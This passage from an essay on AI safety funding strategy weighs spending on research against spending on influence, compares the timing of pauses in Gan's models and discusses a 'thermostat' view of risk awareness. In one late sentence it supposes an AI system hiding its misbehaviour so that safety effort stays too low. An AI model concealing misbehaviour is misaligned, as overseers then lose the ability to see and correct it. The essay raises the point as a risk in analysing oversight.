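If research and influence are perfect substitutes, only their total matters, and the funder should buy whichever is cheaper. Research is cheaper in the model, so it receives nearly all the money. If they are very poor substitutes, the scarcer one limits preparedness. For example, safety methods are useless when no AI company will adopt them. Cook and Corlouer's model starts with much more research than influence, so with poor substitution the funder has to spend quickly on influence to catch up. At their default level of substitution, the first funder in the table would gain 2.6 times as much from an extra unit of influence as from an extra unit of research. They chose this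 level because they regard AI safety as mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody can solve in practice without influencing AI developers.

If influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, only 8% of the influence bought ten years before AGI is left when AGI arrives, compared with 74% of the research. On its own, this suggests paying for research first and influence later. Rising competition is a reason to buy influence earlier, and in the model spending on influence falls faster than spending on research after 2030, probably because influence has become so expensive. Where influence is hard to replace and either decays fast or quickly becomes more expensive, the best schedule can involve heavy spending now, even if AGI is probably decades away. The funder is then betting that AGI will arrive early, when its influence would count.

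The half-life of influence is an average over kinds that last for very different lengths of time. A friendship with a company's chief scientist may end when the scientist leaves, whereas the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has kept its influence for more than four decades. A funder who wants influence to last until an uncertain alarm should prefer influence that institutions maintain, such as a seat on an official body or a contractual right to inspect, over personal access.

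### Danger before the alarm, and influence that buys time

In Cook and Corlouer's model, all the danger comes at the moment AGI arrives. Only the preparedness reached by then counts, so money spent late can help as much as money spent early. If danger instead accumulates over months or years, early work protects against more of it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and doing safety research. Danger grows with each month that a powerful model is in use and with each increase in capability, and safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger from then on. When the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, the company should provide more of it early, unless safety research becomes more productive very quickly. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance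 of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, compares early and late pauses in which a company does safety research instead of improving its AI. In a late pause, researchers may learn more because they can study more advanced systems, and their knowledge has less time to become outdated. But a late pause cannot undo danger that people have already faced. The same trade-off applies to when a philanthropic reserve is spent. The break-ins of 2026, which happened well before AGI, are some evidence that danger does not all arrive on a single date.

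Gan also shows that the benefit of delay comes from what researchers learn in the extra time. Slowing down by itself spreads the same advances over more months, so powerful models are in use for longer, which can increase the total danger. In one version, the company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path later, when its computing power has grown and improving its AI takes a smaller share. If computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only as productive as the plan requires.

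Cook and Corlouer's model largely leaves out delay, because influence cannot change the date of AGI. They suggest letting influence lengthen the alarm phase and expect that this would shift spending towards influence, although they doubt that a funder could do much to delay an early arrival. A longer alarm phase would be valuable even in the existing model, where doubling its length adds far more influence than doubling the budget. If delay helps only when the extra time is used for research, research and influence also become harder to substitute for each other, since a funder who wins an extra year from governments needs researchers ready to use it.

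The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) supports a late delay. He considers the interests of people who already exist, who could lose out by waiting because advanced AI might extend or improve their lives. He finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He adds that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A funder who accepted this view would want influence that peaks during the alarm phase, when a company has AGI and must decide whether to release it. Someone who gave more weight to future generations might prefer an earlier and longer delay.

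### Awareness of risk as a thermostat

Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is that it leaves out research paid for by others. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, some people working on AI safety argued that other groups' effort responds predictably to warnings, because awareness of risk regulates it much as a thermostat regulates heating. When visible failures frighten companies and governments, they put more effort into safety. That reduces the number of visible failures, so people worry less and effort falls again.

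If that is right, a grant to prevent the failures people notice may partly replace work that companies would have done anyway. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing behaviour by their products, and those reasons became stronger after the incident. A philanthropic dollar achieves more when it funds work that neither fear nor profit would have produced, such as ambitious research with no use in current products, methods for verifying a treaty, and policy advocacy.

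A thermostat of this kind responds to how safe AI looks, so effort would stay too low if an AI system hid its misbehaviour. It is also slow and uneven, as the different reactions of AI companies and the White House to the 2026 incidents showed. It also cannot correct for a failure too severe to recover from.

On this argument, a large warning most benefits advocates who have already described the danger and have a plan ready to adopt. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows, and it gives funders a reason to pay for advocacy before the warning comes. AI companies may respond by spending more on lobbying, which would reduce the benefit. But they are at a disadvantage in a debate about safety because the public distrusts their leaders.

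The argument also affects what a reserve should fund. If an alarm leads companies to spend billions on safety research, a philanthropist's research money will add little. The reserve would then be more useful for work that companies won't fund in an emergency, such as independent checks on their claims or help for legislators drafting rules that the companies oppose.
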